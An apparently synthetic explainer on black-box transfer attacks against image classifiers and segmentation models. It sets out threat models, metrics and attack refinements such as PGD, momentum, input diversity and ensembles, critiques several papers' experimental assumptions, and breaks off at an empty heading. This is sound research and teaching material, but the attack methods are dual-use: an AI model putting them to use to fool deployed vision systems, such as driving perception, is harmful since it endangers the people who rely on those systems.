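# Intra-domain and cross-domain black-box transfer attacks on vision models

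## What are transfer attacks, and what do intra-domain and cross-domain mean?

A transfer attack is a way to make a computer-vision model fail on an image without any access to that model. The attacker alters the image until it fools a different model, called the surrogate, whose weights the attacker has, and then submits the altered image to the target model. This can work because separately trained neural networks tend to share some mistakes. The attack is intra-domain if the surrogate and target are different models trained on the same kind of data, and cross-domain if their training data differs too.

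An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that changes too small to notice could make an image classifier give almost any answer. A fair share of their examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a disjoint set of images, which suggests the changes did not merely exploit an accident of one training run. On handwritten digits, examples built on a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with two layers of 100 units, but examples built on the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors in the larger one. Random noise of greater size caused no errors in either.

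*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 follow-up, hypothesizes that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set, and so share its weaknesses. If that is right, transfer should weaken as the two models' training sets become less similar.

### The optimisation problem and the budget

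Let x be an image, y its correct label and f a model. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, define the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation. With the constraint that most of this literature uses, it reads:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

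Among all images close enough to x, the attacker looks for the one on which the model is most wrong. The norm in the constraint is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a different picture. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025), which introduces an attack on segmentation models, uses 8/255. Wang and colleagues use 16/255 for their attacks on classifiers, and results at the two budgets are not comparable.

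The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, say "bus" for a picture of a dog, and succeeds only if the model gives that answer. The 2013 formulation was targeted: the attacker fixed the false label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. In the modern form, the attacker fixes the size of the change and looks for the one that does the most damage.

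To solve the problem the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the model more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this once and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

An iterative attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard version, starts from a random point near x. Park and colleagues run it for 20 steps of 2/255 each.

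### White-box, query-based and transfer attacks

Computing that gradient directly requires the model's architecture and weights. An attacker who has them for the target itself can mount a white-box attack, which nearly always succeeds on an undefended model. Owners of commercial systems seldom release their weights, so most practical interest is in black-box attacks, where the attacker cannot see the target's internals.

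A query-based attack relies only on the target's outputs. The attacker submits an image, reads the class scores (or only the winning label, if that is all the system reveals), adjusts the image and tries again. This can take a great many queries. *CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on cross-domain attacks, argues that a target's owner can easily detect and block so many queries.

A transfer attack avoids the exchange altogether. Write f_s for the surrogate and f_t for the target. The attacker solves

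$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_s(x'), y)$$

and hopes that f_t(x^adv) ≠ y. The target f_t appears nowhere in the optimisation. Every loss and every gradient comes from the surrogate, on the attacker's own machine, and the target's owner has nothing to notice until the finished image arrives. The threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) makes this explicit: full access to one or more surrogates, and zero queries to the target while the attacker builds the example.

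The drawback is that the procedure gives the attacker no way to tell whether the image will fool the target, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks carry no guarantee of success. When Wang and colleagues ran an iterative version of FGSM with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate, the altered images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. Stronger attacks narrow the gap, but a near-perfect success rate on the surrogate is still a poor predictor of success on the target.

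### Measuring success

Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of images on which the attack changes the target's output as intended. For untargeted attacks on classifiers, Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target labels wrongly. Other papers report accuracy under attack, which is the share of altered images that the target still labels correctly. The two add up to 100% when measured on the same images.

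The simple count overstates the success rate if the target already misclassifies some clean images. Suppose it classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and only 600 of those 900 after the attack. Accuracy under attack is 60%, so the simple count gives a success rate of 40%. But the target had already misclassified 100 of those 400 images before the attack. Among the 900 images it originally got right, the attack succeeded on 300, or 33%.

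Attacks on semantic segmentation need a different measure of success, because a segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. The network computes a score for each class at each pixel and picks the highest. Driving research relies heavily on one segmentation dataset, Cityscapes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German, and score models on 19 classes. A model makes around two million predictions for each Cityscapes image, so an attack can succeed on some pixels and fail on others. An untargeted attack aims to make as many pixels as possible wrong. A targeted attack might change an object's predicted boundary to a chosen wrong shape, as Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*.

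The obvious score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class. The standard one, according to *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017), is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, take the pixels that the model correctly gave to that class (true positives, TP) and divide by those plus the pixels it wrongly gave to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class it missed (false negatives, FN):

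$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

The next step is to average over the classes. For example, suppose a toy image has eight pixels, of which five are road, two are car and one is a person. Before the attack, the model's only mistake is that it labels one car pixel as road. After the attack, its only new mistake is that it labels the person pixel as road too.

| Class | Before: TP / (TP + FP + FN) | IoU | After: TP / (TP + FP + FN) | IoU |
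|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 / (5 + 1 + 0) | 83.3% | 5 / (5 + 2 + 0) | 71.4% |
| Car | 1 / (1 + 0 + 1) | 50.0% | 1 / (1 + 0 + 1) | 50.0% |
| Person | 1 / (1 + 0 + 0) | 100.0% | 0 / (0 + 0 + 1) | 0.0% |
| Mean (mIoU) | | 77.8% | | 40.5% |

Pixel accuracy falls only from 87.5% to 75%, but mIoU falls by 37.3 points because it gives the class that vanished as much weight as the road, which fills most of the picture. Equal weighting is arguably right for a car's vision system. In practice, researchers pool the counts over the whole test set instead of averaging image by image. Cordts and colleagues add up all the TP, FP and FN before dividing, and leave out pixels that the annotators marked as void.

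Papers report these scores in ways that are easy to mix up. Some give the mIoU that remains after the attack, where lower means a stronger attack, and others give the drop, where higher means stronger. The drop can be in points or as a percentage of the clean score. The toy model, for example, lost 37.3 points, or 48% of its clean score. Cordts and colleagues found that always predicting the most common class at each pixel position, without looking at the image, scores roughly 10% on Cityscapes, so an attacked model that scores lower is doing worse than a fixed guess.

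### The two settings

The names that this subject now uses for segmentation come from a 2024 paper at IJCAI, an artificial-intelligence conference. There Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *GenSeg*, present a generator attack, meaning a network that they train once and that then perturbs any image in a single pass. They test it in two scenarios:

- Cross-model intra-domain: the attacker "lacks access to the target model", and surrogate and target have both learned from the same domain.
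- Cross-model cross-domain: the attacker is "unaware of the target model's architecture", and surrogate and target have learned from different domains.

The two scenarios differ in training domain, which here means the distribution of images a model learned from together with its set of labels. Both are "cross-model", and in both the attacker cannot inspect the target model. The definitions could suggest that the attacker's knowledge of the target also differs, because one uses "lacks access" and the other "unaware of the architecture". Zhang and colleagues add that the cross-domain scenario is closer to real-world conditions, but this is a claim about deployed systems that does not follow from the definitions.

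Other papers use different names for this distinction. Li and colleagues call the intra-domain setting "cross-architecture". *FACL-Attack* (2024) calls it "cross-model", and notes that its cross-domain tests are mostly cross-model as well. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) calls the intra-domain case "standard" and the alternatives "strict" or "cross-distribution". Guo and colleagues refer to cross-dataset transferability. Perhaps the most confusing usage is in *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022), which treats changes of domain and architecture separately, so a "cross-domain" attack there need not cross architectures.

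Papers often make the intra-domain assumption without naming it. In its general description of transfer attacks, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) mentions in passing that the surrogate and target must solve identical tasks. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that many supposedly black-box attacks use the target's training dataset and number of classes, and that this inflates their scores. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "black-box" alone which setting a paper tested.

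### One target, attacked from two sides

Suppose the target is PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, with a ResNet-50 backbone to extract features. It was trained on Cityscapes to label street scenes, and the attacker cannot inspect it.

In the intra-domain setting, the attacker obtains another Cityscapes model, for instance a DeepLabv3 with the larger ResNet-101 backbone. Both networks use the same 19 classes, so the attacker can take a street photograph with its correct label map, run PGD on the DeepLabv3, and send the result to the PSPNet. Park and colleagues tested this pair with an attack that was not tailored to segmentation, and the PSPNet's mIoU fell from 64.6% on clean images to 15.2% on the altered ones.

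Now suppose the attacker has no Cityscapes data or model, only a model trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of general photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. Both label sets include cars, people and buses, but Pascal VOC has no classes for road or sky, so the surrogate treats them as background. The y in the attack formula therefore no longer fits the surrogate's output, and the attacker may not have a label map for the street scene anyway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual iterative attacks cannot run here, while their trained generator needs only the image. An attacker can also drop the labels and disturb the surrogate's intermediate features instead, as Li and colleagues do. Targeted attacks are harder still, because there is no obvious way to aim at a class the surrogate has never learned. According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks*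 (2025), cross-domain attacks could only be untargeted until recently.

Changing the domain weakens the attack. A GenSeg generator trained on Pascal VOC lowered the mIoU of a Cityscapes PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone by 23.3 points, less than half the 55.4 points that a Cityscapes PSPNet lost when the generator was trained on Cityscapes. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure comes from a side experiment for which Zhang and colleagues do not state the backbone.

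Two domains can also be further apart than this pair of datasets. Pascal VOC contains some street scenes, as Cordts and colleagues note, though it does not specialise in them. The models may also be related, since the network that guided GenSeg's training was a pretrained ResNet-50, the same design as the target's backbone. Such similarities can matter a good deal for transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports tests on every ordered pair among 60 detectors of faked images, 3,540 pairs for each attack. Transfer rose when two detectors shared a backbone, training data or pretraining data, but which factor mattered most depended on the attack.

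## What does the attacker know in each setting?

The attacker cannot inspect the target model in either setting. The settings differ in what else the attacker has, such as data, labels, related models, and perhaps permission to send queries. The names papers give their settings leave out much of this, so it is easier to compare the settings item by item.

### What there is to know

A black-box attacker by definition does not know the target's weights, and usually does not know its architecture either. Knowing the architecture alone would help somewhat, since the attacker could choose a surrogate model with the same architecture.

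An attacker can use the target's training images to train a surrogate, or to train the network in a generator attack. An attacker who lacks the images may still be able to get a model trained on them. Many of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and anyone can download such a classifier without the photographs. This gives the attacker much of what the images would have provided.

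Knowing the label set is separate from knowing the training photographs, because different photographs can carry the same labels. If the surrogate lacks the target model's label set, the attacker cannot use the ordinary loss or aim directly at a chosen class, as in the Pascal VOC example.

Many vision models start their training from public weights instead of random values. If the surrogate and target share a starting point, they may remain similar even after training on different data. Papers seldom list a shared starting point among their assumptions. Li and colleagues control for it by training all their target models from scratch, so no target starts from weights trained on ImageNet, the dataset used to build their surrogate.

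Preprocessing gets even less attention. A vision system typically resizes an image and rescales its colour values before the network receives it, and resizing can blur a perturbation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, test an attack on datasets whose images range from 32 by 32 to 448 by 448 pixels. One of the networks in their ImageNet tests takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so they craft the adversarial images for it at that size, which in effect assumes that the attacker knows the target's input size.

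An attacker also needs clean images to alter, and these can reveal information about the target. For each target model, Li and colleagues draw 500 random images from the test set of the target's own dataset, although their attacker supposedly knows nothing about the target's data. Someone with 500 flower photographs could guess that the target classifies flowers, and could even train a model on them. The assumption that the attacker knows nothing holds only because the attack doesn't use the images in these ways.

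The last item is whether the attacker may query the target. A pure transfer attack makes no queries, but some methods described as transfer attacks first send the target a few ordinary images.

### Three black-box scenarios

Li and colleagues complain that black-box scenarios differ from paper to paper, and sort them into three.

In the intra-domain setting, also called the cross-architecture scenario, the attacker cannot access the target's architecture, weights or gradients. But the attacker can generally train a surrogate on the same dataset as the target, so the target's training data and label set are accessible.

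In the relaxed cross-domain scenario, the attacker has only a small portion of the training data or labels. In the "no-box" attack, for example, the attacker cannot query the target but can train a small surrogate on a sample from the same distribution as the target's training set.

In the strict cross-domain scenario, the attacker has no information about the target. Li and colleagues specifically list its parameters, architecture, training data and label space as unknown.

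The table covers the items above for each of these scenarios and, for comparison, for the white-box attacker. "Not specified" means the definition does not cover that item.

| Does the attacker have... | White-box | Intra-domain (cross-architecture) | Relaxed cross-domain | Strict cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training images | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a few | No |
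| Label set | Yes | Yes | Perhaps part of it | No |
| Pretrained starting weights | Yes | Not specified | No | No |
| Input preprocessing | Yes | Not specified | No | No |
| Images to attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to query | Yes | No | No | No |

The relaxed scenario is the least precisely defined of the three. "Data or labels" covers both an attacker with a few hundred of the target's training images and one who has only read a list of its classes, but only the first can train a surrogate. Li and colleagues exclude relaxed-scenario attacks from their experiments because they consider any information about the target domain a violation of the strict scenario.

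The word "strict" can also mislead, because it refers to the attacker's lack of knowledge about the target, not to how different the two domains are. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may still have a surrogate trained on similar images. This is rather likely with ImageNet, which Zhang, Li and colleagues choose as the attacker's only source of knowledge partly because it contains most of the categories that are common in real life. For example, a strict attack from ImageNet on a bird classifier assumes no knowledge of the target, even though the surrogate was trained on many images of birds.

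### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

A generator attack uses two sets of images. The attacker trains the generator on one, and the surrogate was trained earlier, as an ordinary classifier, on the other. Either set can come from outside the target's domain, and papers have called an attack "cross-domain" in both cases.

The ambiguity goes back to the paper that popularized the term "cross-domain". *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) introduces CDA, an attack that trains a generator on images such as paintings, comics or chest X-rays and then uses it to perturb ImageNet photographs. In most of the paper's experiments, both the target and the surrogate that guides the generator are ImageNet classifiers. Although the generator is not trained on ImageNet photographs, the surrogate was trained on more than a million of them. These experiments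 are therefore intra-domain under the definitions used for segmentation, which are based on the training domains of the surrogate and target.

One experiment restricts the attacker further by using ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The attacker then has neither the target's training images nor a model trained on them. The paper reports results from both kinds of experiment against the same ImageNet target, VGG-19, at a perturbation budget of 10/255. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes.

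| Images for training the generator | Surrogate | Fooling rate on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 93.3% |
| Paintings | ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 85.9% |
| Paintings | ChexNet, trained on chest X-rays | 47.1% |
| Chest X-rays | ChexNet, trained on chest X-rays | 40.8% |
| None (random noise) | None | 23.6% |

Replacing the generator's photographs with paintings weakened the attack by about 7 points, and replacing the ResNet-152 surrogate with ChexNet weakened it by another 39. The change of domain does not explain all of the second drop, because ChexNet also has a different architecture. Architecture matters here, since the generator trained on paintings reached 99.0% when the surrogate was VGG-16, a close relative of the target. Even so, the comparison suggests that the surrogate's training data matters much more than the generator's, so an attacker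 who has an ImageNet classifier loses little by not having the ImageNet photographs.

The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to about 99% at a budget of 10/255 for perturbations learned on "Paintings, Cartoons or Medical images", but the results near 99% all come from ImageNet-trained surrogates. With ChexNet as the surrogate, the best result at that budget was 48.5%, from a generator trained on comics. The paper's conclusion claims about 88% and 72% "without having any knowledge of data distribution or label space". Those figures do come from ChexNet, but at a budget of 32/255, where random noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's predictions and 40% to 47% of the other two targets' predictions.

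Naseer and colleagues define a "cross-domain black-box" attacker as one who lacks the target's label space, its training distribution and any model trained on it, and they present only the ChexNet results under that heading. Their ordinary "black-box" attacker, who has a model pretrained on the target's distribution but no knowledge of that distribution, is harder to make sense of. The main problem, though, is that the title and abstract use "cross-domain" for everything.

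Zhang, Li and colleagues use only the stricter meaning in their threat model. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's training distribution, has no model trained on it, and cannot query the target. They credit CDA's chest X-ray experiment as the first attempt at such an attack and call its strength moderate. Their own attack reverses the direction, using a generator and surrogate models trained only on ImageNet to attack classifiers for seven other datasets, including house numbers, birds, cars and aircraft.

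They also rule out the setting in the table's third row, where the generator's images come from a domain foreign to both the surrogate and the target, arguing that a realistic attacker may know only one domain. This seems unnecessarily strict. ChexNet's fooling rate was 6 points higher with paintings than with chest X-rays, and an attacker can download paintings without knowing anything about the target.

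### Surrogates that share no classes with the target

A domain includes both images and labels, and experiments can vary them separately. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, the 2020 paper that called its setting "cross-distribution", used models that had many classes in common but no training images, and attacked only the shared classes. In a follow-up, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) removed the shared classes as well and tried to make the target model predict a chosen wrong class that the surrogate had never learned.

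One solution is to use one of the surrogate's classes as a stand-in for the class the attacker wants the target to predict. The attacker first submits some ordinary images from each of the surrogate's classes to the target and records the predicted labels. The target can only predict its own classes, so these labels show which of its classes resemble which of the surrogate's. For example, targets tended to label beetles as spiders. To make the target predict "spider", the attacker perturbs a clean image until the surrogate's final output or intermediate features resemble those for a beetle, hoping that the target will again predict "spider".

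In two of their three tests, Inkawhich and colleagues combine ImageNet classes into 30 broad classes, each made from five original ones, and train the surrogates on 15 and the targets on the other 15. In the easier test, both sets include dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder one, all the dogs are in the surrogates' set, and all the cats and road vehicles are in the targets'. The third test uses surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack models trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene categories. About ten classes overlap between the two datasets. The researchers report that they could reliably attack a variety of target classes in every test. In the first two, however, both sets of photographs come from ImageNet, so these tests change the labels but not the general look of the images.

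The method needs less from the target than an intra-domain attack does, because the surrogates train on no data from the target's distribution. The attacker still needs clean images from that distribution to alter, the names of the target's classes, and answers to some queries. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the number of queries as small and note that the top label is enough of an answer, but a table that covers every class of an ImageNet surrogate takes at least 1,000 queries. The attacker sends them only once, before making any adversarial image, and they contain nothing suspicious, so the target's owner would have little reason to block them.

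None of the three scenarios quite fits this attacker. The strict scenario doesn't allow queries, and neither does the relaxed one, which allows only some data or labels. Li and colleagues distinguish the method from their own because it "still needs partial data from the target domain". If that refers to the clean images, their own attack needs them too. The more important difference is that only this attacker may query the target model.

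### Stated and enacted assumptions

The threat model a paper states in its introduction or method section can differ from the one implied by its choice of models, data and settings.

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacks segmentation models by optimising the perturbation on copies of the image with only random patches left visible. The paper states that the attacker has no access to any information about the target model or its training data, which would make this a strict cross-domain attack. But the paper's next sentence says the attacker can also build a surrogate that "closely resembles the target model", and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without information about the target.

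Song and colleagues do not state which data the surrogates were trained on, but it was almost certainly the same data as the targets, which makes the attack intra-domain. On both Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, the same twelve models (four segmentation networks with three backbones each) serve as surrogates and as targets. The attack's loss also compares the surrogate's prediction with the correct label map, which works only if the surrogate uses the dataset's classes.

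The paper reports 288 combinations, pairing twelve surrogates with twelve targets on two datasets. In 24 of them, the surrogate and target are the same model, so the attack is not black-box, and the scores look like those of a white-box attack. For example, when the Cityscapes version of FCN, an early segmentation network, with a MobileNet backbone is both surrogate and target, its mIoU falls by 56.0 points from a clean score of 56.4. Including these pairs is common practice and provides a useful reference point, but they should not be counted as successful transfers.

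A reader who accepts the stated threat model will think the attack was shown to transfer across domains, but the experiments only tested transfer within a domain. This does not make the attack weak, since intra-domain results are also useful.

Tuning is a less visible source of knowledge about the target. If researchers try several values for an attack's settings, such as the number of iterations or the step size, on the target models and keep the best, the attack benefits from feedback that a transfer attacker never gets. This amounts to querying the target before the experiment begins.

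Li and colleagues define the strict scenario, which forbids any information about the target, but they use such information to tune their own attack. They run it on all 16 target models with between 10 and 60 iterations, find that more iterations sometimes weaken the attack, and choose 30 to balance performance across the datasets. They also vary the step size against the same targets. The rival attacks run with fixed settings or as ready-made generators, so they apparently had no such advantage. Using one setting for all 16 models limits how much the tuning could have helped, and the tuning probably can't account for an average lead of 11 points.

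Zhang, Li and colleagues improve their generator by randomly shifting and rescaling the pixel values that the surrogate receives during training. They choose the range of this variation by measuring accuracy on several domains, including the target domains that are supposedly unknown. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, raising one value from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered the accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers by about 3 more points. In the main results, the whole refinement lowers those classifiers' average accuracy from 51.1% to 43.2%. As much as two fifths of the improvement may thus depend on a value that the attacker could only have guessed, but more than half would remain even with a bad guess.

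Song and colleagues tune SegTrans against one target, a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, on Pascal VOC. Their default settings match the values at which its performance peaked or levelled off on that target. They then use the same target, dataset and surrogates to compare SegTrans with rival attacks, and it beats the best rival by an average of 10.5 points. If tuning explained this lead, the lead should shrink on other targets and datasets. It shrinks to 3.2 points for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes and to 3.9 points for a PSPNet on Pascal VOC, but it is 10.5 points again for the PSPNet on Cityscapes, where both the target and the dataset are different. Tuning may therefore have inflated some of the results, but it can't be the whole reason for the lead.

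Researchers can avoid the problem with little extra work. Inkawhich and colleagues also have to choose which of the surrogate's layers to attack. To do this, they take a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, both trained on the attacker's own classes, and attack each one using the other as the surrogate. They don't use the real target until the settings are final.

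## How well do attacks transfer between architectures trained on the same data?

In image classification, attacks now transfer well between convolutional networks trained on the same data. Transfer from a convolutional network to a vision transformer is less reliable and depends heavily on the attack. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, success rates against one transformer ranged from 7.5% to 90.6% across attacks that used the same surrogate, images and perturbation budget.

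A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any of them, however far apart they are. Because of this difference, an attack built on one design might not affect the other.

### Why attacks transfer

The surrogate's gradient helps against the target only if the two models' gradients have something in common. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, make this precise by treating the loss as roughly linear around the image. If δ is the perturbation, then

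$$L(f_t(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f_t(x), y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(f_t(x), y)$$

The last term is the damage. It grows with the size of the target's gradient, which the attacker can't influence, and with how well δ aligns with that gradient. The attacker computes δ from the surrogate's gradient.

For example, take two linear classifiers with four inputs. Each multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. For an image in the positive class, this total is also the margin by which the classifier is right. The surrogate's weights are (2, −1, 1, 0.5) and the target's are (1, −2, −0.5, 1). The attacker moves each input by ε against the sign of the surrogate's weight on that input.

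| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Change to the input | −ε | +ε | −ε | −ε | |
| Target's weight | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | |
| Effect on the target's margin | −ε | −2ε | +0.5ε | −ε | −3.5ε |

The transferred attack lowers the target's margin by 3.5ε. An attacker who knew the target's weights would have moved all four inputs in the right direction and lowered the margin by 4.5ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The transferred attack achieves 78% of that reduction because the two models' weights differ in sign only for the third input, which has the target's smallest weight. Random signs would leave the margin unchanged on average.

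Suppose both models give the image a margin of 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The attack lowers the surrogate's margin by 0.45, which fools it, but lowers the target's by only 0.35, so the target still classifies the image correctly. If ε is 0.12, the attack fools both. A modest increase in ε can therefore make an attack transfer.

Demontis and colleagues also identify the variance of the surrogate's loss as a factor. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but a deep network's gradient changes from point to point. A complex surrogate can have an irregular loss surface with local peaks that exist only in that model, and an attack that climbs one may fail even against the same kind of classifier trained on different data. In tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, simpler models typically made better surrogates, and targets with larger gradients were easier to fool. These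 are small problems compared with ImageNet, so the advice to pick a simple surrogate may not carry over to large networks.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better from robust surrogates, such as those trained on adversarial examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer better from robust models to ordinary ones than in the other direction. It attributes this to robust models being sensitive to compact regions of the image, while ordinary models are sensitive to broader, noisier regions. But among models that all have some defence, more robustness did not clearly help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and uses one model from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlations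 between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, these results cannot rule out a moderate effect.

Gradient alignment describes when an attack transfers, but not why separately trained networks have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similarity to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and calls it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if such a perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds. Two networks trained on the same images will probably learn similar non-robust features,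 and a perturbation that flips those features will mislead both networks.

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which most labels look wrong to a person. For each image, they picked a class at random, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier predicted that class, and stored it with that label. A new classifier trained on this dataset still reached good accuracy on ordinary test images with correct labels. Only the perturbations connected the training images with their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also identify cats in real photographs.

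The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful features, and a classifier trained on those learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. The explanation of transfer holds despite both objections because it only requires the two models to share features that a small perturbation can flip.

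### What the refinements of PGD change

PGD repeats one update, here written for the surrogate f_s:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π_ε moves the image back within the budget. Wang and colleagues use a variant called I-FGSM, which starts from the clean image instead of a random point near it. They take ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255.

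I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, but it fools other models less often than the single-step FGSM does. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate only 49.2% of the time, but it fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the transformer ViT 11.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% and 7.5% for I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that I-FGSM's extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that other models lack.

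Another, simpler reason may be that I-FGSM changes many pixels by less than FGSM does. Its ten steps of 1.6/255 use the whole budget only if a pixel value moves in the same direction each time, and two steps cancel out whenever the gradient changes sign. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks that use the full budget to make the surrogate as wrong as possible tend to transfer better than those that stop at the smallest change that fools it.

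**Momentum** addresses both problems. The attack keeps a running sum of past gradients and follows the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The division puts all the gradients on the same scale, and μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients decays. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients are 3, 2 and −1. I-FGSM would reverse direction at the third step, but the momentum attack would not, because its running sum is 3, 5 and then 4. A direction that appears at only one step therefore has little influence. Adding momentum to I-FGSM, which gives MI-FGSM, raised the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT.

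Later gradient-based attacks average the gradient over random points near the current image, or search for a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the image barely affect the loss. A broad peak in the surrogate's loss is more likely than a narrow one to overlap with a peak in the target's. These attacks therefore reduce the problem that Demontis and colleagues found in irregular surrogates, without changing the surrogate.

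**Input diversity** transforms the image at random before each gradient computation. In the original version, the attack resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. If R is the random transformation, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L(f_s(R(x_t)), y)$$

A perturbation that depends on the exact position of each pixel will fail on many of the transformed copies, so the optimisation favours patterns that survive. Data augmentation uses the same reasoning, training a network on altered copies of its images to stop it from memorising them. More recent attacks shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, or bend it. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing improves transfer from ordinary surrogates but often worsens it from adversarially trained ones, sometimes to below that of an attack with no transformations.

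**Feature-level losses** replace the objective. Instead of making the surrogate's final answer wrong, the attack disturbs the activations φ of an intermediate layer, in the simplest case by maximising the distance

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

The final layers turn features into class scores in a network-specific way, while intermediate layers are more likely to contain features that other networks also use. A simple distance between features treats all activations alike. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) instead gives more weight to activations that matter for the object. It computes the gradient with respect to the features on several randomly masked copies of the image and averages the results, so importance specific to one copy tends to cancel out.

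FIA's results suggest that features described as shared across architectures may be shared only among CNNs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA had a higher success rate than the plain momentum attack on VGG-16 (71.2% vs. 57.9%) but a slightly lower one on ViT (12.6% vs. 14.5%).

**Ensembles** attack several surrogates at once by maximising their average loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

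When an attacker optimizes a perturbation against N surrogates together, exploiting a peculiarity of one gains little because it does not affect the other N − 1. The attacker has to find weaknesses that the surrogates share, which are more likely to exist in the target as well.

### Current success rates by method

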